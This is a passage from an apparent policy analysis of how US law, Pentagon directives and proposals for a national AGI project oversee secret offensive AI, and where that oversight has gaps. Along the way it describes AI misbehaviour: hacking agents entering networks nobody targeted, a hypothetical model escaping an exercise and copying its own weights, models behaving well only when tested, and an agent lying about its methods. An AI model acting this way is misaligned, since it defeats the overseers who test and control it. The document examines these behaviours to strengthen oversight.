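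Congressional committees have firmer rights to information about hacking than about most secret AI. Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber weapon. Every quarter, the secretary must also send them the "aggregated results" of legal reviews of such weapons. Another section of the Code requires quarterly briefings on military cyber operations, including clandestine ones. The notification rules exclude covert action, which the executive branch reports to the intelligence committees instead. Legislators can learn that the military used a cyber weapon, but they won't learn that the weapon also entered a network nobody had named as a target unless an official noticed and mentioned it. The aggregated results are also unlikely to reveal a single strange test run.

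Lawyers, inspectors and legislators work mainly from what testers and operators have recorded. They can stop officials from ignoring a known fault, but they will probably miss any fault that the testers missed.

### The cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. The office had 94 staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The official reason, given in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the department field good weapons quickly or use its resources well. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator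 Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts "dangerous" in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later counted the office's authorised civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

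| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A work stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also lost secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee.

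The staff cuts have harmed oversight of offensive AI less than the headline figures suggest, because the cyber team has recovered nearly all its posts. Hegseth could also point out that the armed services conduct their own operational tests, so a smaller supervising office need not mean fewer tests. But GAO found a loss of oversight capacity and asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programmes. An agent that a hacking unit builds for itself might never appear on DOT&E's list. Cutting the staff who carry out internal checks also makes it hard to ask the public to rely on those checks.

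### The argument from speed

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" officials should remove, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI. The Navy has since adopted the same judgement about risk in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

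It isn't clear what Hegseth meant by alignment. CNAS points out that the strategy never defines the word, while a Pentagon glossary defines it as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values". By that definition, a model that lectures its users could count as imperfectly aligned, and few commanders would delay a weapon to fix that.

Read as a claim about misalignment, the argument weighs the expected harm from delay against the expected harm from a failure. Suppose two months of extra testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Skipping the tests makes sense only if the delay would do more than 3 per cent as much harm as the failure. Hegseth's published strategy does not estimate either side of this comparison, and the answer could differ greatly between a tool for drafting memos and an agent that can disable a power grid.

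The argument holds only if rivals are close enough, behind or ahead, for a few months to matter, and if their AI works. China's military also wants language models in its command systems, so the race is real. But Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that outsiders find it hard to verify what a state's military AI can do, partly because states have concealed how much of the work is done by people rather than AI. A rival that rushes out unreliable agents may gain nothing, and if the United States hurries, it might only persuade that rival to hurry too.

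The argument from speed also requires failures to be visible, survivable and easy to correct. The strategy calls for rapid iteration in which "failure accelerates learning". That is reasonable for a drone that visibly crashes, but not for an agent whose break-ins go undiscovered for months, as some of Claude's did even though Anthropic had all the logs. The argument also requires that the danger not grow much faster than the benefit as models improve, and CNAS thinks misalignment may well worsen with capability. The argument is therefore strongest in wartime, for tools that commanders can easily withdraw, and much weaker for a hacking agent working in peacetime on networks its operators can't fully see.

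### The military's own standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that the Pentagon has accepted foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, under lower standards than it applies to other dangerous equipment. The standards for that other equipment start from a risk threshold, the highest rate of harm that society will accept from a particular use. Engineers must then make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system stays under the threshold in its intended setting. On one common scale, a safety system at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail no more than 0.01 per cent of those times.

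The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate these models, but it tested their general capabilities instead, and a unit for rapid experimentation then replaced it. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve each aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. A model's score on puzzles reveals little about whether it should choose targets. The former intelligence official in The Cipher Brief trusts internal checks far more than they do, but agrees with them on this point and wants testers to approve a model separately for each mission. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy pilot, goes further in an Associated Press interview published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), calling large language models "inherently unreliable" and unfit for settings where people could die.

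Khlaaf and Myers West are awkward allies for people who worry about misalignment, because they consider much of that worry speculative and blame it for loosening the meaning of "safety". They wrote in 2025, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. They define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in undesirable or hazardous ways. By that definition, a test agent that breaks into an outside company is unsafe, whatever was happening inside it.

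The usual reply is that the old standards suit a different kind of software. Engineers can work out what a conventional program will do by tracing its explicit rules. CNAS explains that they can't do this with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers. This is a fair objection to the old methods of inspection but a weaker one to the thresholds, because a limit on how often a system may cause harm doesn't depend on how the system works.

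The thresholds are hard to meet. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than 10 per cent of the time, testers need 29 trials without a failure. For a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, as with the one-in-10,000 fault, they need about 30,000. If a new model arrives every month, they must run 1,000 trials a day and start again with each model. That would be impossible with a tank, but a hacking agent runs on computers, and Anthropic had more than 140,000 test runs to search after its own incidents. It is harder to make the trials resemble a real enemy network closely enough that the agent behaves as it would in an attack. Despite these difficulties, CNAS wants agencies to test for misalignment separately from ordinary unreliability, and to consider buying from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can help to check another's.

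## Proposals for a government-run AI project

The Pentagon's testers and lawyers mostly check AI that somebody else has made. In a government-run AI project, the same government would direct the development of the most capable AI, keep it secret, use it and judge whether it was safe. Supporters think this is the most careful way to build such a system, while opponents think it would remove the people most likely to notice a mistake.

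### The forecast and the recommendation

The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be leading an effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In this scenario, the leading companies "voluntarily" merge, Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the government need not own the companies.

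Aschenbrenner presents a government-run AI project mainly as a prediction, but also calls it the only sane option. The project would be highly secret, with constant monitoring of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. Senators would then know who was in charge, but not necessarily how the models behaved.

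In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of mental work. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) treats the commission's wording as one sign of how thoroughly nuclear comparisons have come to dominate AI policy. The recommendation had no legal force, and Congress has not publicly created such a programme.

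### What the government has started

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, nine months after the energy secretary had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the task is quite different. The Energy Department must connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, then use it to train models for particular sciences and agents that help run experiments. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

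Genesis is therefore a real programme, but it differs from the project Aschenbrenner described. The order provides for universities, students and publications, and it does not direct the department to build the world's most capable general model in secret. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, research results and partnerships, and on any further authority it needs, but the required topics do not include accidents or unexpected behaviour by the models.

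Genesis moved closer to military work in June 2026, when Trump told the energy secretary in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to use the mission to develop ways of applying AI to national security. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security computing centres, and lets agencies develop AI internally where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product. A secret state project would need most of these things, so the memorandum makes one easier to start. But it does not create one, and agencies must still normally adapt commercial or open-source AI.

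The "Super Intelligence Force" is less of a government AI project than Genesis, despite its name. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, as a task force to coordinate federal work on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026), the other members are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers the group would have or who would oversee it. Days earlier, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which does little to bring their companies under government control.

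Others want the state to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Like the commission's programme and Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory, nationalization remains a proposal.

### Why one project might be safer

A single project could follow one set of rules about when to stop. Companies find it hard to stop alone, because a less careful competitor may carry on. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that Anthropic's own safety policy let it lower its safeguards if such a competitor was pulling ahead.

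Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of ignoring a warning that should make them stop. If they decide independently, there is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one will carry on (1 − 0.9⁵). A single project with equally good judgement would have only a 10 per cent chance of carrying on. This advantage would shrink if the project were more reckless than a typical company, and would disappear if fear of China raised its chance of ignoring the warning to 41 per cent.

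Aschenbrenner also argues that a country with a lead over its rivals can use some of that lead to solve safety problems, while competing companies would have to agree to slow down together. He doubts that regulators could keep up if AI were improving every week, and wants a chain of command that can make hard decisions quickly. He is confident that start-ups would make those decisions worse than the government would, but not that the government would make them well.

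The other main argument is about the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who copies them can run the model, with or without its safeguards. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year's work on how to set up a national project, asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. It also concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious finding by RAND, a research organisation, that companies may be unable to keep out the best-resourced states without government help.

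Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on the effects of merging the West's leading AI efforts, points out that the government could protect several companies, or make them protect themselves, without running a project of its own. The June 2026 memorandum does some of this by offering "willing" companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and joint security exercises. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money for each, so Forethought expects its weights to be harder to steal. It also expects more spies to try, because the weights would be more valuable, and can't tell which effect would be larger.

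Forethought also thinks the gain from ending competition may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project might race each other, and regulators could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also has benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible. Pooling the country's chips might give the United States a longer lead over China and therefore more time to pause, but China might respond by pooling its own. Politicians who had set up a project to beat China might also find it very hard to pause development.

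### Concentrated power

Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would give too few people too much power. The merged project would have no Western competitor, its leaders would work closely with one president, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. Forethought is very uncertain about this and calls its work a rough research note.

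Forethought argues that when several companies develop AI, experts outside each one have the skill and motive to expose its bad practices. It worries that insiders at a single project could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve everyone. If the people in charge intended this, the model would not strictly be misaligned, but testers would still have to look for a hidden aim in much the same way as they would for misalignment.

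Centralisation causes most of this damage, even without secrecy. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its logs for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one. If both companies had belonged to the same project, there would have been no second company to act on the disclosure. Secrecy would make the damage worse by shutting out the academics, journalists and nonprofit testers who might otherwise provide independent checks.

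Aschenbrenner replies that such power is safer with a democratic state than with a chief executive. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas, in Aschenbrenner's view, the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a strong argument against leaving everything to companies. But Gibbons notes that a US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, so even the old institutions leave the gravest decision to one person. Putting every leading laboratory under the president would give one person the power that several people now hold.

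Forethought suggests ways to spread the power of a single project. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the project could publish its models' capabilities and risks. However, a government can cancel such policies, and Forethought had seen no plan that looked nearly strong enough to prevent that.

### An open project

A large state AI programme can be public. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025), the latter a former head of the Pentagon's AI office, propose an AGI programme modelled on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. They say each cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. The army ran the Manhattan Project in secret, while civilians ran Apollo in public. The proposed AGI programme would pay for safety research, education and civilian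 uses.

They object largely to the secrecy. They think people will distrust AI that comes out of a hidden military laboratory, and might then reject useful versions of it too. They believe American nuclear power lost the public's trust because of the same kind of association, even though by their count it killed 11 people in 70 years.

An open project would help outsiders find misalignment only if it gave them access to the right things, such as the model's logs. Chessen and Martell also want to protect expensive models from theft, so part of their programme would be closed. The programme could still publish its test methods, report its accidents and let outsiders question the model under supervision, each of which would be much harder in a classified project.

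### Rivals who feel threatened

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang object that a bid for superintelligence would provoke other countries. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In Hastings-Woodhouse's summary, rivals who feared that one state was about to gain a decisive advantage would try to sabotage its project through spying or cyberattacks, and would escalate if that failed.

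Centralisation creates much of this danger. A single national project looks more like a bid for dominance than several companies selling chatbots do, and its data centre is a more tempting target. The size of the lead also matters, since a private company on the verge of superintelligence would frighten China too. Secrecy might hide the project for a while, but a rival that found out would have to guess how close the project was to success and might well assume the worst.

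Provocation could also weaken oversight inside the project. Staff targeted by foreign spies have good reason to share less information with colleagues. Leaders who expect sabotage may wrongly blame an enemy for a model's odd behaviour, or treat an employee who raises an alarm as a saboteur.

Chessen and Martell think a peaceful, scientific project would alarm China less. That may be true in its early stages, but an open project with a powerful enough model would pose much the same threat. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that a forecast like Aschenbrenner's can be self-fulfilling, because officials who hear that a national race is inevitable may start one. His forecast circulated widely before the commission made its recommendation, but this doesn't show that it changed any official's mind.

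### Doubts that a state project is coming

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises about fast progress and military importance but rejects his conclusion that a government-run project is inevitable. Electricity is essential to every modern army, yet the United States never put the whole industry under secret control. The state usually buys what it needs on the open market and keeps only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a bomber. Nuclear weapons were unusual because the state controlled so much of their production. If AI is a general-purpose input that becomes a weapon only when the military adds tools, data and instructions, the military can keep those additions secret without taking control of the rest.

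A reader replied beneath the post that AI differs from electricity in an important way. Building the largest model takes an enormous, expensive cluster of chips, but a thief can get the model without one by stealing its weights, so the state would want to guard the model itself. This is a good reason for strict security at AI companies, but it would justify a merger only if the government showed that it couldn't secure the companies without one.

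Events so far fit the doubters' view better, since in late 2026 the Pentagon still gets its best models from companies. But Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it hasn't failed yet.

If the doubters are right, most of the harm from centralisation won't happen, since outsiders can still test the public model and companies can still learn from each other. But outsiders can't test the secret additions that turn a chatbot into a hacking agent, so opposing a state project doesn't address the worry about offensive AI. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a much broader objection, that every technological revolution brings calls for central control. That may be a reason to distrust such calls, but it doesn't help decide who should test secret weapons.

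### How a careful project could work

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a state project less dangerous if it happens, without arguing for or against one. The proposal is the most detailed of those discussed here, and would give people who notice a problem a way to reach those who have the power to stop the work.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders in three situations:

- at regular intervals, such as every quarter;
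- whenever they increased a model's "effective compute" by a set amount, counting both the computing power used in training and improvements in how efficiently the training uses it;
- whenever a model showed any ability on a list drawn up in advance.

Thresholds for effective compute could be based on existing company policies. OpenAI's called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold one. A 16-fold increase would trigger four reports under OpenAI's threshold, two under Anthropic's and one under DeepMind's. Hastings-Woodhouse wants teams to report an ability well before it is dangerous enough to require a pause, so that leaders have time to react.

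Urgent reports would travel through a system like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies use to warn the president of a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Staff who thought their managers were ignoring a danger could use a dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants. An NRC employee can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of three reviews. Ideally, the panel members know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. The panel would have to try to settle the disagreement, which is more than many government dissent channels require.

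The law may not protect people who use this channel. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to prove when nobody fully understands the model's behaviour. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Any technical employee, however junior, could also halt a training run by contacting a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the order. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power with a cord that stops the production line. Even if 300 employees each stopped training by mistake for an hour once a year, the project would lose only 300 hours, or about 3.4 per cent of the year. A spy on the staff could abuse the power, so longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

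Even without an alarm, work would stop at set checkpoints: before and after the main training run, before anyone in the project used the model, and each time the model was about to gain access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case showing that the risk was below an agreed limit. The project could continue only if a supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts voted for it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board this power by law.

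A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and internal auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety methods. Neither group would be responsible for finishing the model.

### One alarm on its way to the board

Suppose a technician is testing a half-trained model in a sealed hacking exercise. The model finds a way out and starts copying its own weights to another machine. The technician calls the senior colleague on duty, who stops the training run. The design keeps that colleague away from the model so that the model can't persuade them to let the run continue.

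The technician now has about an hour to send a written explanation to the auditors and the risk team. An escape attempt would presumably be on the list of reportable behaviour, so an urgent message should also reach the project's leaders and the president. If the auditors and the risk team find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.

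The board can extend the pause for as long as it likes. To restart training, the technical team must explain why the model tried to escape and show why continuing is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty fixes, such as retraining the model until it stops trying to escape, can teach it to hide the behaviour instead. A restart needs a supermajority, though the design doesn't specify the threshold. Under a two-thirds rule, a board of five would need four votes.

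The technician's manager may have a more reassuring explanation, perhaps that somebody set up the exercise wrongly and the model treated the second machine as part of it. Anthropic first gave a similar account of its models' break-ins and later changed its mind. If the manager's view prevails, the technician can take the disagreement to the dissent panel.

The design is weakest in the first hour of a pause. A pause longer than an hour needs senior approval, which suggests that training restarts if nobody senior gives it. But Hastings-Woodhouse also says teams must present a safety case to the board before they restart, and allows staff to settle some concerns at a lower level. A busy manager could use the looser reading to resume training before the board heard about the concern. It would be safer to continue the pause until someone outside the manager's chain of command agreed to lift it.

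This route also depends on the technician seeing the escape. A model that detects that the exercise is a test may behave well throughout it. The safety cases are meant to catch this, because the team must show that the model is safe, not just report no problems. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed the rules would therefore probably have to stop, perhaps for a long time, and its leaders would face strong pressure to change the rules.

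### The president and the board

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing the board roughly as the government chooses the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. If restarting training took four votes, one party's members could not do it alone.

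This would give the board some independence, but the president would still pick all the candidates. Few people understand the risks of advanced AI well, and many of them might already work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from CAISI and independent groups such as METR. Members would also need protection from dismissal. In June 2025 Trump fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

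A president could also overrule the board. The design lets the president halt training alone, but it has no procedure for when the president orders a restart that the board has refused. The order would probably go to the senior colleague on duty, who would have to choose between obeying the president and obeying an act of Congress. The board could complain to Congress or perhaps go to court, but judges usually defer to the president on national security, and the evidence would be secret. The nuclear safety board is little help as a precedent, because the energy secretary may reject its recommendations. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the AI board's decisions would bind the project, which is an improvement on paper, but only Congress could punish a president who broke the law by overriding them.

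The public might never hear of the dispute. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate and report to Congress, but the public version would leave out material that officials considered a threat to national security, probably including the alarming test result. The design doesn't require the project to tell other AI developers about the escape. China might find out first, because Hastings-Woodhouse recommends telling Beijing about a long pause, ideally with evidence it could verify, in the hope of starting talks on a treaty.

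Outside evaluators with security clearances could narrow this gap, but the board would have little say over many offensive uses of the finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board as far as possible to the safety of training and research, and leaves strategic decisions to the rest of the government. If a general asked for a copy of the model to attack a foreign power grid, the board might claim a vote because the model would gain access to new systems. The general could reply that choosing how to attack an enemy is a strategic decision. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is no clear line between safety and strategy, and the design doesn't specify who would settle the dispute.

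## Which evaluation and reporting rules reach secret offensive AI

The safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need a new act of Congress. Existing rules require the US military to test much of its offensive AI, including hacking agents, but the organisation that builds or uses a system does most of the testing, and few people outside the Pentagon see the results. None of the main federal texts mentions misalignment by name.

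Five of these texts matter most. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), or Instruction 3600.03, governs the testing of cyber weapons. In June 2026 the White House issued the memorandum on national security AI known as NSPM-11, three days after it issued Executive Order 14409, on commercial models that are good at hacking. The fifth is section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy.

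| Rule | Does it reach offensive AI? | Who tests? | Who hears the results? | Who can waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Physical weapons, but not hacking tools | The armed services, with Pentagon oversight | The senior officials who approve the weapon | The deputy defense secretary, for urgent military need |
| Instruction 3600.03 | Cyber weapons used under military authority | Mainly the service or command responsible for the weapon | Military commanders, a Pentagon working group and two senior offices | Senior commanders, for some tests |
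| NSPM-11 | All national security AI | Each agency | Left to later documents | No general waiver of testing |
| Executive Order 14409 | Commercial models whose makers volunteer them | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director judging the result | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Developers can decline to take part |
| Section 1533 | Deployed Pentagon systems with at least 500 users a year | The Pentagon | Congress's defence committees, through progress briefings | No waiver in the section |

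### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the strictest of these rules for the weapons it covers. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get instructions from an operator. Any later substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review.

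The directive also applies the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, one of which comes close to describing misalignment. Under the "governable" principle, engineers must build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch off a system that shows "unintended behavior". This covers behaviour caused by a bug as well as behaviour caused by a goal that nobody intended.

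The directive doesn't apply to hacking agents, because its 2023 text excludes all autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover a model that writes messages for an influence operation, and it probably doesn't cover software that only offers commanders a list of targets.

The exclusion removes both the six senior signatures and the requirement to stop or ask for help when an attack goes beyond what the commander intended. There is a fair case for treating software separately on signatures, because a missile design may stay the same for years, whereas an agent may get a new model every month, and six signatures a month would be hard to collect. But the requirement to stop or ask for help would suit a hacking agent very well.

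NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026 to update the directive. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The order to revise it mentions the chain of command and the "deliberate adoption" of AI but not cyber tools, so it gives the Pentagon no particular reason to drop the exclusion for them. Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked in June how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents in weapons the Pentagon had fielded too hastily.

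Outsiders can't easily tell how well the directive works even for the weapons it covers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons under review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), they were still "largely unforthcoming" nearly three years later. But according to Lawfare, a law and national security site, Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act strengthens Congress's oversight of autonomous weapons and lets it see more of the Pentagon's legal analysis.

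### The instruction on cyber weapons

Hacking agents fall instead under Instruction 3600.03, which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, approved in July 2026. It covers cyber weapons and the tools that get them into a network. Any code that uses "decision logic" to cause an attack counts, explicitly including AI. An agent like the one Army Cyber Command plans under ECHOTRIBBLE would therefore need testing, which is meant to give commanders a measurable degree of confidence that a weapon "performs as designed".

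Before the tests begin, the organisation responsible for the weapon must assess the hazards, including possible contact with critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, and set limits on what the testers may do. Testers then work through a standard table of 26 considerations, such as whether an enemy could detect the weapon or trace it to its owner. They may skip any that don't apply, but they must record why.

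Misalignment is not one of the 26 entries, though several would cover some of its effects. "Collateral damage" covers unintended harm to systems outside the target, so testers ought to notice an agent that strays onto a hospital's network. "Co-optability" is the risk that somebody takes over the weapon without permission, and "misuse" is its wrong or improper use. Both seem mainly about what people do with the tool. No entry is specifically about an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it, conceals what it did or behaves better because it recognises a test.

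Suppose an agent disables the right server in all 200 trials but lies about how it got in during six of them. It would score perfectly on any simple measure of performance. A careful tester might still compare its reports with its logs, perhaps under "reliability" or "command and control", but the table doesn't require it. The detailed standards, which are in a separate guidebook on a Pentagon website for authorised users, may well include such a check, although the guidebook dates from August 2024, when hacking agents were much less capable.

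Classifying agents could also be a problem. In the table, collateral damage typically applies to attack tools and access tools but not to platforms, the software from which operators plan and run attacks. An agent that plans an attack and then carries it out could be classified as a tool or a platform, and testers who choose platform might overlook collateral damage. Testers can adapt the table to each weapon, so they could easily fix this if they notice it.

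Other parts of the instruction would help find misalignment even though they don't mention it. Evaluators must record the conditions in which a weapon would fail. For the agent that learned to run right instead of reaching the coin, this ought to mean testing it with the coin moved. Evaluators must also keep evaluating weapons in use, with data from real operations. This is probably the most valuable requirement, because data from a real attack may expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

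Developers must report updates to the weapon and changes in the networks it will target. The official who leads cyber testing for each service or command then decides whether to test the weapon again. The text doesn't say that replacing the model always requires a new test, so if an agent gets a new model each month, its safety depends heavily on that official's standing policy.

#### Where the instruction stops

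The instruction leaves the NSA to test its own signals intelligence tools, which collect communications and other electronic data. It also generally excludes work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs intelligence and covert action. Cyber Command might therefore have to test an agent before using it to shut down a network, while the NSA could use the same agent to spy on that network without following the instruction. This gap is serious because the reported use of Claude Mythos for offensive operations was at the NSA.

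The instruction also excludes unmodified, publicly available software. If a soldier asks an ordinary commercial model to write an exploit, the exploit needs testing but the model may not. If engineers write code that lets the model carry out the attack itself, that code is a cyber weapon, and the instruction also covers the other tools the mission depends on. Testers should then examine the whole agent, but programme managers in a hurry could argue that the commercial model inside it is exempt.

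Weapons that the Pentagon approved before July 2026 also keep their approval, though new versions and new decisions to field them must follow the instruction.

#### Testers, readers and waivers

The service or command responsible for the weapon does most of the testing, sometimes with the contractor that built it. Evaluators must be able to reach an independent judgement, but they don't have to come from outside the Pentagon. The operational test office that Hegseth cut also assesses cyber weapons on its oversight list and reports on them to Congress.

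Test records go into a repository run by Cyber Command or another combatant command, one of the military's top-level operational headquarters. "Authorized individuals" can ask to review them. Each year, a working group with members from across the Pentagon sends a summary to the operational test office and Michael's office. The group also runs a website where testers share lessons, so an Army tester could learn from a fault that the Navy found. The instruction provides no similar route for findings to reach CAISI, the company that made the model or other AI developers.

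In an emergency, combatant commanders can waive "one or more, but not all" of the test considerations. Those acting under Cyber Command's authority must ask its commander for the waiver. The commander can set how long it lasts, and the request form lets them request one with no time limit. The officer who grants the waiver may therefore also be responsible for the operation's success.

A waiver request must explain the urgency and the risk of skipping the test. Testers still have to complete the skipped test later, and the yearly summary must cover any "unintended consequences". These safeguards are a sensible compromise for an ordinary reliability problem, but if an agent can spread through a network in an hour, a test after the attack or a report at the end of the year may come too late.

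### The presidential memorandum

NSPM-11 has the widest reach of the federal texts because it covers every agency that builds or uses national security AI, including the NSA. It also comes closest to requiring alignment. In it, the White House ordered agencies to use only AI designed to be reliable, robust, "steerable" and controllable. It defined a system as steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they give it, which many AI researchers would call alignment. Agencies must also prioritise research on these qualities.

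Checking whether an agency's AI is steerable is much harder than requiring it to be, however, and the memorandum leaves the methods to later documents. The White House set a September 3 deadline for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which must include reporting requirements. A classified annex was due the same day. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence then had until October 3 to submit standard testing methods, for publication only "where appropriate". The most important rules on offensive AI could be in the annex, in which case outsiders would have no way of knowing how good they are.

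The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, so none of its orders depend on the definition. The definition covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from lost data or degraded performance, whether caused by accident or attack. It would fit misalignment badly, because an agent that breaks into an extra network to finish its mission faster has arguably improved its performance.

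#### What the memorandum replaced

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum of October 2024. NSM-25 came with a public framework that banned some national security uses of AI. Agencies had to keep an inventory of other "high-impact" uses and, for each one, assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. The framework was mostly about rights and safety rather than hidden goals, and agencies could grant waivers. But it gave outsiders a list of minimum practices to compare with what agencies did.

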